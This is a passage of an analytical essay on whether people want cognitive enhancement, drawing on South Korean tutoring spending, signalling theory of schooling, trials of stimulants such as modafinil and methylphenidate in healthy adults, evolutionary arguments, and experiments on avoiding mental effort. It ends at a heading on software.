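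Some of this spending isn't for learning to think. Arts and sports made up more than a third of monthly spending on elementary pupils in 2024. Parents who both work also send children to private academies so that they aren't alone in the afternoon. The education ministry attributes part of the 2025 fall in spending to more after-school care and extra lessons in schools, and spending fell most for elementary pupils, who need the most supervision.

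For the rest, the likely motive is rank. A good is positional when its value depends on having more of it than other people do. Suppose a university has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, who each study 20 hours a week. A family that pays for five extra hours of tutoring a week improves its child's chances. If every family does the same, roughly the same 100 children get in, but all 1,000 families have paid, and any family that stopped alone would reduce its child's chances.

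South Korean parents appear to feel caught in a competition over private tutoring. Edaily's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026) reported that a state research institute had identified competitive pressure on parents as the root cause of rising costs. As their anxiety grows, parents buy more expensive lessons rather than more hours. Edaily's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026) reported a Seoul survey in which more than 80 per cent of parents who buy tutoring found the cost stressful but fewer than 5 per cent planned to cut it. The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reported that households with unmarried children spent 7.1 per cent more on private education while their disposable income fell by 2.9 per cent.

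This spending is hard to explain if people are simply indifferent to cognitive enhancement. These parents need not enjoy or admire learning. They pay because better marks help their children get something else, which is how Bostrom expects agents to treat an instrumental good. The spending also complicates his remark that an agent competing with others of similar powers may find it not worth investing in more resources. When the number of places is fixed and the applicants are nearly equal, a small advantage can decide who gets in, so each family has more reason to spend.

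Income also limits how much parents spend on lessons. Yonhap reported that households earning at least 8 million won a month spent 662,000 won per child, while those earning under 3 million spent 192,000. The poorer parents may care just as much about their children's marks, and 52.8 per cent of their children still took lessons.

The survey measures spending in won and time in hours, but not whether the children think any better as a result. A lesson in how to answer last year's exam questions may raise a child's rank and do little else for him.

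### Buying a better mind or a certificate

The same doubt applies to schooling generally. Abel and Deitz left open how far employers pay graduates for ability they already had, an explanation that economists call the signalling theory. In an invented example, some applicants for a job would produce $60,000 a year and others $40,000, but an employer can't tell them apart. A course that teaches nothing but awards a certificate takes time and effort worth $10,000 to the abler applicants and $30,000 to the others. If employers pay certificate holders $20,000 more and the job lasts one year, only the abler applicants gain by taking the course. Employers can then rely on the certificate to identify them.

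Wages alone can't show how much real schooling signals ability rather than builds it. Even the wage gains from compulsory schooling are consistent with signaling. A student who stays in school only because the law requires it has the same school record as classmates who would have stayed anyway, so employers might pay him more even if he learned nothing that year.

Psacharopoulos and Patrinos note that private employers reward schooling more than public ones do, and take this as support for the view that schooling makes people more productive. A company loses money if it pays people more for a useless certificate, whereas a government may do so because its pay scale requires it. But the employers in the invented example are also private and rational, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the certificate carries useful information than that the course taught anything.

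Tests given years later are more convincing, because a certificate doesn't help anyone answer test questions. Cappellari and colleagues conclude from the test gains after school reforms that greater skill is a leading explanation of why schooling raises pay. They are less sure about university. Finishing college had twice the effect on skills of an average year of schooling. They suggest that college may teach more, or that the degree may work as a signal that gets graduates into jobs where their skills don't fade, in which case the signal itself contributes to their higher skills.

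So signalling alone can't explain the pay gain from schooling, but researchers haven't agreed on how the gain divides between signalling and learning. These studies also measure what school does for people, which may differ from what people want from it. For example, a student can learn a great deal on a course that she took only for the salary.

### How far schooling measures a drive

School improves minds on average, but the regret of former dropouts suggests they may not have known what they were giving up. Staying is also expensive for a poor family and tedious for a pupil who dislikes lessons, though Oreopoulos argues that dislike can't fully explain dropping out. Leaving school is therefore not good evidence that a pupil doesn't care about his own mind.

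Heavy spending on schooling is no easier to interpret, because a year of school combines any improvement in thinking with higher pay, a certificate, a place in a ranking and childcare. The people paying are also often not the people learning. A mother in Seoul who spends 800,000 won a month on her son's mathematics lessons shows how much she wants him to get into a good university, but she may have no interest in learning mathematics herself.

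The record supports the more limited claim that people who show little appetite for learning itself will pay a lot for it when something they want depends on it and they face close competition. We can't infer from schooling how much they would pay for better thinking alone, because schooling also provides a certificate and costs years of wages.

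## Evidence from drug trials, brain training and evolution

Taking a smart pill is a simpler choice than spending a year in school. The pill brings no certificate and doesn't require giving up wages, and any benefit arrives within hours, so impatience is no reason to refuse it. Refusing a cheap pill would therefore be good evidence of a weak drive for cognitive enhancement, but only if the pill works. Trials in healthy volunteers help to show how well the pills on sale work.

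### What stimulants do for rested adults

People who want a smart drug usually take one of three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep in the daytime, and methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). American doctors also prescribe dextroamphetamine, an ingredient of Adderall, for both conditions. All three drugs increase the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, which carry signals between brain cells, but nobody knows exactly how that would improve thinking in healthy people.

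Stimulants help tired people most. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* raises the possibility that they remember more only because they are more awake. A pill that restores a sleepy night nurse to her usual performance is useful, but it doesn't show that she could exceed it, so the trials that matter here are those in rested adults.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy adults took a dose of one of the drugs or a placebo (a dummy pill) and then did tests of memory, attention or self-control, usually 1.5 to 2.5 hours later. The tests used different scales, so they divided the average difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If people recalled 20 words on the placebo and 21 on the drug, and the standard deviation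 was 5 words, the effect would be 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% interval) | Abilities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating of memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; self-control, 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

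The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so a drug whose interval includes zero may have had no effect.

Methylphenidate had the best results. Its overall effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and its effect on recall would move them to about the 67th. The overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points on the IQ scale, which is within the range that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found for a year of school. But these laboratory tests were not IQ tests, and the benefit probably disappears when the drug wears off.

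The modafinil result is less reliable. Roberts and colleagues tested eight abilities and found a clear gain only in updating, the replacement of old items in memory with new ones. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, eight independent tests of a useless drug would produce at least one apparent effect about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The updating result also changed when they left out individual studies. They had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.2 was too small to matter, and modafinil's overall effect was just under that.

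The results Roberts and colleagues report are too uncertain to support their conclusion that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop studying it. The estimated effect is as large as methylphenidate's, but it comes from fewer studies, and their results varied more. The interval around it includes both no effect and a nearly moderate one. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall that found no effect on any of numerous tests, including tests of memory and creativity. That trial was only large enough to detect medium effects, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2.

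Twenty-two other published papers did not report usable figures, and many of them had found no effect, so the true averages may be lower than the ones in the table. The studies also cover only the first dose, mostly in people in their twenties, so they don't show what happens to a student who takes a pill every day for the month before exams.

Side effects are another drawback of these drugs. According to *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*, people tolerate modafinil well, but it commonly causes anxiety, headache, insomnia, nausea, dizziness and an irregular heartbeat. Methylphenidate is easier to abuse, and Roberts and colleagues note that an overdose can cause hallucinations, paranoia and seizures. The law is only a small obstacle for some buyers. In Britain it is illegal to supply modafinil without a prescription but not to possess it, and *The Dark Side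 of “Smart Drugs”* reports that British users can easily get methylphenidate online without a prescription.

In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), scientists who had just reviewed the modafinil trials argued that many of the tests are too easy to show the drug's full benefits. If healthy people already score 19 out of 20, a drug can barely raise their scores, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. When the reviewers accounted for this, modafinil's benefits looked stronger and covered more abilities. If they are right, harder tests should show larger gains.

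### A harder test

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave all three drugs to people working on a hard test called the knapsack problem, in which they choose items for a bag to get the highest total value without going over a weight limit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg. A lamp weighs 6 kg and is worth $12, and each of two clocks weighs 5 kg and is worth $9. An obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilo. That is the lamp, at $2 a kilo, but packing it leaves no room for a clock, and the two clocks together are worth $18. With 12 items to choose from, there are 4,096 possible combinations, too many to check one by one in a few minutes. Bowman and colleagues see the same difficulty in everyday tasks such as planning the stops on a delivery round.

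Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 visited a laboratory four times, at least a week apart. Each time they took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The order varied between volunteers, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule contained which treatment. Ninety minutes later the volunteers attempted eight knapsack problems on a laptop, twice each, with four minutes per attempt. The software added up the weights and values, so the task required little arithmetic, and it recorded every item they added or removed.

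Volunteers found the best solution in about half of their attempts, so they had plenty of room to improve. On the drugs, their chance of finding it did not change significantly, and the value of what they packed was slightly lower. They put in more effort on methylphenidate, spending about 29 seconds longer and making six more moves per problem, and on dextroamphetamine, spending about 19 seconds longer and making seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could be due to chance. Volunteers on methylphenidate spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo.

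The volunteers searched more on the drugs, but less systematically. On all three drugs, each move added less value, and the average drop was about as large as the drop from making a problem 1.5 points harder on a scale of 0 to 4. Earlier work had shown that a person's result depends on the quality of the first full bag they pack. On the drugs, that first bag shared fewer items with the best solution.

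The drugs also affected good and poor performers differently. Volunteers who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's productivity on the placebo and on a drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck varying from week to week would push these correlations towards zero but would not make them negative. Still, 40 people is a small sample for a claim about individual differences. Bowman and colleagues also excluded anyone who had taken psychotropic medication before, so regular users may respond differently.

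This result counts against the idea that harder tests would reveal larger benefits, at least for problems that need systematic search. In an earlier study without drugs, *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) watched people attempt knapsack problems. Participants kept working well past the point where more effort improved the result. Few found the best solution, and those who did appeared not to realise it. Such people already try hard enough, so a drug that makes them try harder would help them little.

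Extra effort is useful for some kinds of work. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. The drug may make studying more bearable for a student who has 300 anatomical terms to learn by Friday, though it wouldn't improve her judgement. The 0.43 for recall suggests that it might also help her remember the terms.

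### Brain training and other methods without drugs

Practice is an alternative to pills. Brain-training companies sell short computer exercises in memory, attention or reasoning to customers who hope for transfer, meaning improvement at tasks they haven't practised. A commuter who plays a number-memory game every morning will learn to remember longer strings of numbers, but she probably bought the game because she forgets people's names. Reviewers of this research have mostly found clear gains on the practised exercises, smaller gains on similar tasks, and little improvement on very different tasks or in daily life. If so, people who quit after a week lose very little.

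School seems to have a wider effect, as the birthday cut-off studies suggested, perhaps because a year of school is much longer and more varied than a month of games. The drug trials also have a transfer problem. Bowman and colleagues gave their volunteers four standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time as well as the knapsack problems. How much a drug helped or harmed someone on those tests did not predict how it affected the same person on the knapsack problems.

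*Pills or Push-Ups?* compares caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with computer training, physical exercise and sleep, and concludes that the drugs are no more effective than the other methods. Most people can therefore get a benefit similar to that of a smart drug by going to bed earlier. Sleep needs no prescription, but many people still don't get more of it. An extra hour of sleep takes up an hour of the evening, which may be the only hour a parent has to herself, and exercise takes time too.

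### How many people take stimulants to think better

According to *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil*, about 4.8 million American adults, or about 2 per cent, reported using stimulants for non-medical purposes in 2015. Of these, 2.5 million were aged 18 to 25, roughly 7 per cent of that age group. Estimates for students vary widely. The same source puts use among college-aged Americans at 5 to 35 per cent, and Roberts and colleagues give a range of 5 to 55 per cent for people in the United States and Europe who have ever used these drugs.

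Ranges that wide reflect differences in method as well as in behaviour. Some researchers count anyone who has ever tried one pill, some include drugs that others leave out, and they recruit their samples differently. For *Perceived cognitive performance in off‐prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, Teodorini, Rycroft and Smith‐Spark (2024) recruited 249 people through online forums, and 58 per cent of them had used one or both drugs without a prescription. This sample suited their comparison of users with non-users, but it can't show how common use is in the population, because people who take smart drugs are more likely to read forums about them and to answer a questionnaire on the subject. Official surveys may instead underestimate use, because some respondents won't admit to breaking the law.

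Some people take stimulants to get high rather than to think better, and Roberts and colleagues mention students who use them to manage their emotions while studying or to keep study separate from social life. Counting these users makes demand for cognitive enhancement look larger than it is. Roberts and colleagues also see workers becoming more willing to experiment as competition for jobs increases, which resembles the tutoring race in South Korea.

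The weak trial results explain non-use less well than they seem to, because a person's choice depends on what she thinks a pill will do. Roberts and colleagues note that users have high expectations of these drugs. If someone wrongly believes that modafinil would make her much cleverer and still doesn't want it, her refusal is as good evidence of a weak drive for enhancement as it would be if she were right. But we'd have to know that she wasn't put off by side effects or by disapproval of such pills. Prevalence figures don't record people's beliefs or reasons, so they are compatible both with a public that would happily take a safe pill that worked and with one that wouldn't bother.

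Most American adults have caffeine every day, as we would expect if a cheap, legal and familiar product works, but part of this demand has nothing to do with thinking. People also drink coffee for its taste and for company, and regular drinkers may get headaches if they stop. Caffeine pills are better evidence of demand for cognitive enhancement because people don't take them for the flavour, but they are much less popular than coffee. Caffeine, like the prescription stimulants, also helps tired people most, so much of the demand may come from people trying to offset a lack of sleep.

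### The brain's energy and size

Stimulants may do so little for rested people because a healthy brain already works under tight limits. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) notes that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. The brain, heart, digestive tract, kidneys and liver together use 70 per cent of the energy the body needs at rest. In a newborn, the brain alone uses 60 per cent. The mother must supply that energy during pregnancy and breastfeeding, so an infant brain that used more would leave less for her.

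An adult who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 400 of them to run her brain. A brain that used 10 per cent more energy would need another 40 calories a day, less than half a banana, which adds up to about a week's food over a year. That is trivial for someone who can go to a supermarket, but it might have determined whether a hunter-gatherer survived the end of a dry season.

Brain size is limited too. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which cannot widen freely because people walk upright. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that the brain could do more of its growing after birth, but a longer childhood was far more dangerous for our ancestors than it is today. An adult's skull does not expand to make room for more brain.

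Brain size and energy use only partly explain differences in ability. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive capacity at about 0.33, and at about 0.4 in later work. Squaring these figures shows that brain size is associated with 11 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that better cognition may not need more brain tissue, because an animal could use existing areas for new tasks without increasing its total energy use. If that is possible, energy alone doesn't explain why people aren't cleverer.

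### Why selection has not made people smarter

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why, if an enhancement would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They ask the reader to imagine evolution as a very great engineer, and then to look for the places where the comparison fails, because ordinary human engineers might do better there.

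The stimulant methylphenidate increases the activity of dopamine, which the body already makes and regulates. A small genetic change could presumably have raised the usual level, and if that had helped our ancestors survive and raise children, their descendants would have inherited it. Most people don't have such a level, which suggests that it has drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about caffeine and modafinil for a related reason. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so we can't be sure what people lose by sleeping less.

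Biologists who study other animals expect similar drawbacks. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?* argues that selection doesn't always favour animals that learn faster and remember more. Brain tissue takes up space and uses energy, one mental ability can interfere with another, and learning new behaviour quickly doesn't always benefit an animal. The paper therefore predicts that cleverer animals will leave more offspring in some cases and fewer in others.

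### Trade-offs within and between abilities

Too much of one ability can be as bad as too little. Suppose a student is taking an exam with more questions than she has time for. Each question is worth 10 marks, and every minute she spends on it earns half of the marks still available. Moving to the next question and reading it takes two minutes. If she spends t minutes on each question, her marks per minute are

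10 × (1 − 0.5^t) / (t + 2)

| Minutes spent on each question | Marks per question | Marks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 113 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 105 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 94 |

Suppose that a drug makes everyone stay on a question for two minutes longer. A restless student who used to give up after one minute now gives up after three, and her score rises from 100 to 105. Her classmate, who used to spend the ideal two minutes, now spends four, and his score falls from 113 to 94, below hers. The volunteers in the knapsack experiment changed places in a similar way, although Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more random choices rather than excessive persistence.

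Scientists call this pattern an inverted U because a graph of performance rises and then falls as dose or ability increases. Roberts and colleagues report that drugs acting on dopamine and norepinephrine may follow such a curve, so that the best dose depends on a person's starting level. People with ADHD start low on the curve, which may be why the drugs help them more than they help most healthy volunteers. The average effect in healthy people would then be small because it combines gains and losses.

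Improving one ability can also impair another. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* cites de Jongh and colleagues' review of evidence for trade-offs between long-term memory and working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once), and between keeping memories stable and being able to change them. *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* describes laboratory experiments in which stimulation that improved performance on one task came with worse performance on another, but notes that nobody has yet shown this in ordinary life. Mice genetically engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

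*Genomic trade-offs* considers a much more serious harm, which is that gene variants that helped produce the human brain may also have made some people vulnerable to autism or schizophrenia. The sickle-cell gene involves a similar trade-off. One copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious blood disease, so the gene survives where malaria is common. The link between brain evolution and these conditions remains a hypothesis, and it concerns changes over evolutionary time, so it gives no reason to fear that a pill would cause either condition.

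A simple model shows why trade-offs make large gains unlikely. Suppose that focus and watchfulness share a fixed resource, that focus gets a share x, and that each ability is worth the square root of its share. The total value is √x + √(1 − x), which is highest, at 1.41, when each gets half. A pill that raised the share for focus to 0.8 would add 0.19 to the value of focus but reduce the value of watchfulness by 0.26. Someone who took it would notice better concentration and might well recommend the pill, but would be worse off overall.

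### Where people could still improve on evolution

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and Matthew van der Merwe give three broad reasons why a useful enhancement might not have evolved. One is that circumstances have changed. Food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads, so a brain that is bigger or uses more energy is less of a disadvantage than it used to be. Modern life also rewards abstract reasoning and long periods of concentration much more than hunting and gathering did, and our ancestors might have been killed by predators if they concentrated on one task for hours.

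If modern life makes focus twice as valuable, the total in the model of focus and watchfulness becomes 2√x + √(1 − x). The old equal split now scores 2.12, while the new best split, with 0.8 for focus, scores 2.24, an improvement of only about 5 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give methylphenidate and amphetamine as examples of drugs that shift the balance towards focus and away from awareness of one's surroundings. Small average gains in trials, with losses on some tasks, are about what we would expect from such a shift.

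Evolution may also have been unable to produce the trait. Selection works through small changes that must each be useful at the time, so it can get stuck where every small change is harmful and only a large one would help. It is also slow. If a gene gives its carriers a 0.1 per cent advantage in leaving descendants, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1.001 each generation. Going from one person in 10,000 to half the population then takes about ln(9,999)/0.001, or 9,200 generations. At 25 years each, that is 230,000 years, so some useful genes may not have had time to spread.

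Finally, people want things that selection never favoured. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example is contraception, which prevents reproduction but is very useful to the people who choose it. Selection could also work against a mental ability that people enjoy, such as a gift for mathematics, if it led them to have fewer children. Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who uses this explanation to identify the evolutionary disadvantage, which could be a lower birth rate but could also be a serious illness in middle age.

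Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the argument assumes evolution makes everything optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method depends on finding where evolution falls short of the optimum, and that overrating evolution would only produce too many warnings. Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues are more pessimistic than Bostrom. In *Messing with the mind* (2014), they argue that drugs and brain-machine interfaces will not produce augmented brains, because scientists know too little about the pressures that shaped the brain. This ignorance is a good reason to test a drug carefully, but it does not show that the drug will fail. Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a warning that strong trial results can override.

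The exceptions that look most promising are of little use to an adult who wants a better mind today. Bostrom and colleagues suggest extending brain growth in the womb or in infancy, when the person can't choose it. They also suggest increasing mental energy, but trials have not yet found a stimulant that does this and also improves the quality of thinking. Their list of things that evolution could probably never have produced includes fast silicon chips that would help the brain to compute. AI systems already run on such chips, and skull size doesn't limit how many they can use.

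## Experiments on the avoidance of mental effort

A student pays fees and loses wages to take a course, and someone who takes modafinil may sleep badly. Concentrating hard may also be a drawback in itself, even when it takes no extra time or money. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which holds that an animal with two ways to earn the same reward gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. Hull meant physical work. Later writers applied the law to thinking and called people "cognitive misers", but for decades hardly anyone tested this idea directly.

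If they were right, a person could want all the benefits of good thinking and still avoid much of it because she dislikes the effort. She would then have more reason than most to want help with thinking, just as someone who hates arithmetic has more reason to want a calculator.

### Choosing the easier of two tasks

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people choose 500 times each between two face-down decks of cards on a screen. Each choice turned over a card with a coloured number. The player had to say whether the number was less than five if it was blue, and whether it was even if it was purple.

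In one deck, the colour stayed the same as on the previous card 90 per cent of the time, so players could mostly keep applying the same rule. In the other, it stayed the same only 10 per cent of the time, so they had to keep switching. Players were not told about this difference, only that they could move freely between decks and could choose one more often if it began to seem preferable. Psychologists call this a demand-selection task.

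Players chose the easier deck 68 per cent of the time. They weren't trying to finish sooner, because the experimenters had told them the session would last an hour however fast they went. A wish to avoid mistakes doesn't explain the result either, since 14 players made more mistakes on the easier deck and still chose it 80 per cent of the time. Twelve players chose the easier deck 71 per cent of the time but said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it, so they were probably not trying to please anyone.

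Kool and colleagues then varied the task, and other researchers have since used the method. The table includes a large sample from *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* and a smaller one from *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024).

| Source | What made one option harder | People | Choices of the easier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kool and colleagues, first experiment | Frequent switching between rules | 43 | 68% |
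| Second experiment | Frequent changes in which key to press for a letter | 24 | 64% |
| Third experiment | Switching rules, with new symbols for the options in each round | 37 | 67% and 61% in two groups |
| Fourth experiment | Subtractions that require carrying, such as 52 − 17 | 16 | 73% |
| *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* | Switching rules | 811 | 65% |
| *Investigating an effort avoidance account* | Judging numbers of items | 50 | 87% |

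A few people in the first two experiments seemed to prefer the harder option. In the third, the experimenters changed the look and position of the options every round, so that a preference for the left-hand card, for example, could not be mistaken for a preference for effort. Nobody then showed a strong preference for the harder option, but many people had little preference either way. In the subtraction experiment, only seven of the 16 participants clearly preferred the easier problems, and the other nine participants' choices did not differ reliably from chance.

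People also avoid hard decisions. In *Demand Avoidance in Risky Choice*, 199 people across three experiments preferred to choose between gambles whose expected values were easy to tell apart.

People don't seem to avoid mental effort mainly because they lack ability. Among the 811 people in the large sample, those with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. They may simply have noticed sooner which option was harder. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) mentions evidence that people who detect the difference in difficulty avoid effort more.

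### Putting a money price on effort

The demand-selection task shows which option people prefer but not how much they would give up to get it. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured this with a memory test called the N-back. Letters appear one at a time. In the 1-back, players say whether each letter matches the one before. In the 4-back, they compare it with the letter four places earlier, so in the sequence K, T, R, M, K the last letter is a match.

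After practising each level, participants chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. If they chose the harder task, the offer for the 1-back rose by 50 cents, and if they chose the 1-back, it fell by the same amount. Each later change was half the previous one, and after six choices the two offers were about equally attractive. The experimenters picked one of each participant's choices at random and had them repeat that task for the money, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. Participants did not have to score well to be paid, only to keep trying.

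The 25 young adults were as happy with 98 cents for the 1-back as with $2 for the 4-back, so they gave up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The 25 older adults, whose average age was 75, gave up $1.60. The amount people gave up rose steadily with difficulty, even when Westbrook and colleagues accounted for people being slower and less accurate at the harder levels.

In a second experiment, people were offered either $1 or $5. On average, a $1 offer for the 3-back was worth 60 cents to them, and a $5 offer was worth $3.07. If effort reduced every offer by a fixed amount, the $5 offer would also have lost 40 cents. Instead, both offers lost roughly the same share of their value, although the share was somewhat smaller for the $5 offer, most clearly among older people.

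Effort takes more off the value of a larger reward, so raising the stakes may not lead people to choose the harder task. Suppose the easy task pays four-fifths as much as the hard one. An average participant offered 80 cents or $1 takes the easy task. Offered $4 or $5, she still takes it, because the effort makes the $5 worth only $3.07 to her. If the effort had taken off a fixed 40 cents, the hard task would have been worth $4.60, and she would have switched. A program that buys compute at a market price faces a fixed cost of this kind, since the price doesn't rise with the value of the task. However, the participants were choosing between sums of a few dollars, and their choices may not show how people respond when a career depends on the effort.

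In the three experiments of *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (2026), people valued a hard task more highly if they could do it later, but delay made no difference to an easy one. Everyone received the money a month after the experiment whatever they chose, so impatience for the money cannot explain the difference. People seem to have a present bias about effort, giving extra weight to work they must do now.

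### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

People might choose easier tasks without minding the harder ones much. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which people reported how they felt on the same questionnaire. The studies covered 4,670 people and 358 tasks, ranging from computer tests to surgery and flight simulation. After each task, participants rated how hard they had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were.

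On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point of mental effort was associated with 0.85 points more unpleasant feeling, such as frustration. The link held whether or not participants had a university education, had trained for the task, or received feedback. Of the 15 factors examined, only region clearly changed the link, which was weaker in studies from Asia. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

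David and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The average frustration score was about 35 out of 100, so most tasks were not very frustrating. The figures compare the average ratings of different groups, and they can't show whether effort causes frustration or frustration makes a task feel like more effort. Most participants also received a fixed payment or took part as a normal part of their work, so those with harder tasks may have felt underpaid.

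A more basic problem, according to Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, is that the effort question measures how difficult the task was rather than how intensely people thought. It asks how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance. The studies may also have left out thinking that people start on their own initiative, for which theories of motivation predict that more effort goes with less unpleasantness.

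Other research supports their first point. In the two studies of *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025), 902 people read difficult passages, then rated the effort the task demanded and the effort they put in. Demanded effort was associated with frustration and mental exhaustion, while invested effort was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* also provides evidence of this difference. Readers may have tried harder because they enjoyed a passage, so neither finding proves that trying harder makes people feel better. The findings do show that the 0.85 figure cannot represent all mental effort.

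The discomfort of mental work may also matter more than the effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), people rated their effort and discomfort during a memory task. The two ratings rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.46, but only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again.

### Chess, puzzles and need for cognition

Millions of people play chess, and people buy crossword books even though they have no use for the answers. David and colleagues suggest that such people enjoy the activity despite the effort, because the reward of winning or feeling competent outweighs it. But a crossword that came already filled in would be worthless to its buyer, because she can't get the satisfaction without the effort, even if the effort itself is unpleasant. Bijleveld makes a similar point about generative AI, which he told Radboud University can save people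 from annoying brainwork but will also produce less rewarding results.

People also seem to prefer some effort to boredom. In the 12 studies of *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing*, participants chose between a task such as simple addition and no task at all, and showed little sign of avoiding the effort. The volunteers in Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack study even kept working after the extra effort had stopped helping them.

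Psychologists measure how much people like thinking, a trait they call need for cognition, by asking how far they agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". In the experiment of Westbrook and colleagues, participants with a higher need for cognition gave up less money to avoid hard tasks, but the trait accounted for only 10 per cent of the differences between people. Participants could not choose a harder task for less pay, so the experiment could not detect anyone who found the 1-back so dull that they would have paid to do the 2-back.

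The evidence on need for cognition is mixed in other respects. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023) supports the link between need for cognition and choosing more demanding tasks. But FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt by Molden (2025) to replicate the main result of *Cognitive capacity limitations and Need for Cognition differentially predict reward-induced cognitive effort* (Sandra and Otto, 2018). The questionnaire probably captures a real difference between people, but it poorly predicts what a particular person will do for a particular reward.

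Rewards can also make people and animals more willing to work. In a 1979 experiment by Eisenberger and colleagues, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times to earn each reward, and five others only once. The first group later worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever. Eisenberger called this learned industriousness, and researchers have since reported similar effects of rewarding mental effort in people. The theory is that effort becomes rewarding in itself once it has been rewarded often enough. This could explain the weaker link between effort and frustration in Asia, where many pupils spend long hours studying, but so could the translation of the questionnaire. University graduates and experienced workers have presumably often been rewarded for mental effort too, but David and colleagues found no sign that they minded it less. Training may therefore make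 people more willing to think hard without making the effort more pleasant.

### Why thinking might be costly

Kurzban and colleagues explain the feeling of effort as a signal of opportunity cost. They call it "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing with a task, in a passage that *When do we experience effort?* (2026) quotes before rejecting the idea. On this view, checking invoices feels tedious to a man because he could be planning his holiday instead. According to *Feeling the force*, the theory treats daydreaming as an alternative that is always available and immediately rewarding, so a hard task feels worse than an easy one because it leaves less of the mind free to daydream. If the pay is fixed, the feeling should grow as the task goes on, and people should eventually stop trying.

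The other main explanation is that the mental control needed for hard thinking is limited. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* distinguishes several versions of this idea. Hard thinking might use up an energy source such as glucose, it might have to pass through a bottleneck, or the brain's processing units might weaken with continued use. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that older people may find the N-back so effortful because it takes up a larger share of their remaining capacity.

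The experiments don't settle why people avoid mental effort. If thinking drained a limited supply, people should prefer to rest, yet participants in the 12 studies did not avoid simple tasks in favour of doing nothing. But someone doing nothing is also free to daydream, so Kurzban and colleagues have trouble explaining the result too, unless daydreaming in a laboratory soon becomes dull. The explanations also overlap. A bottleneck is one reason a person can't check invoices and plan a holiday at once, and if they could do both, checking invoices wouldn't mean giving up the planning.

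### What might carry over to software

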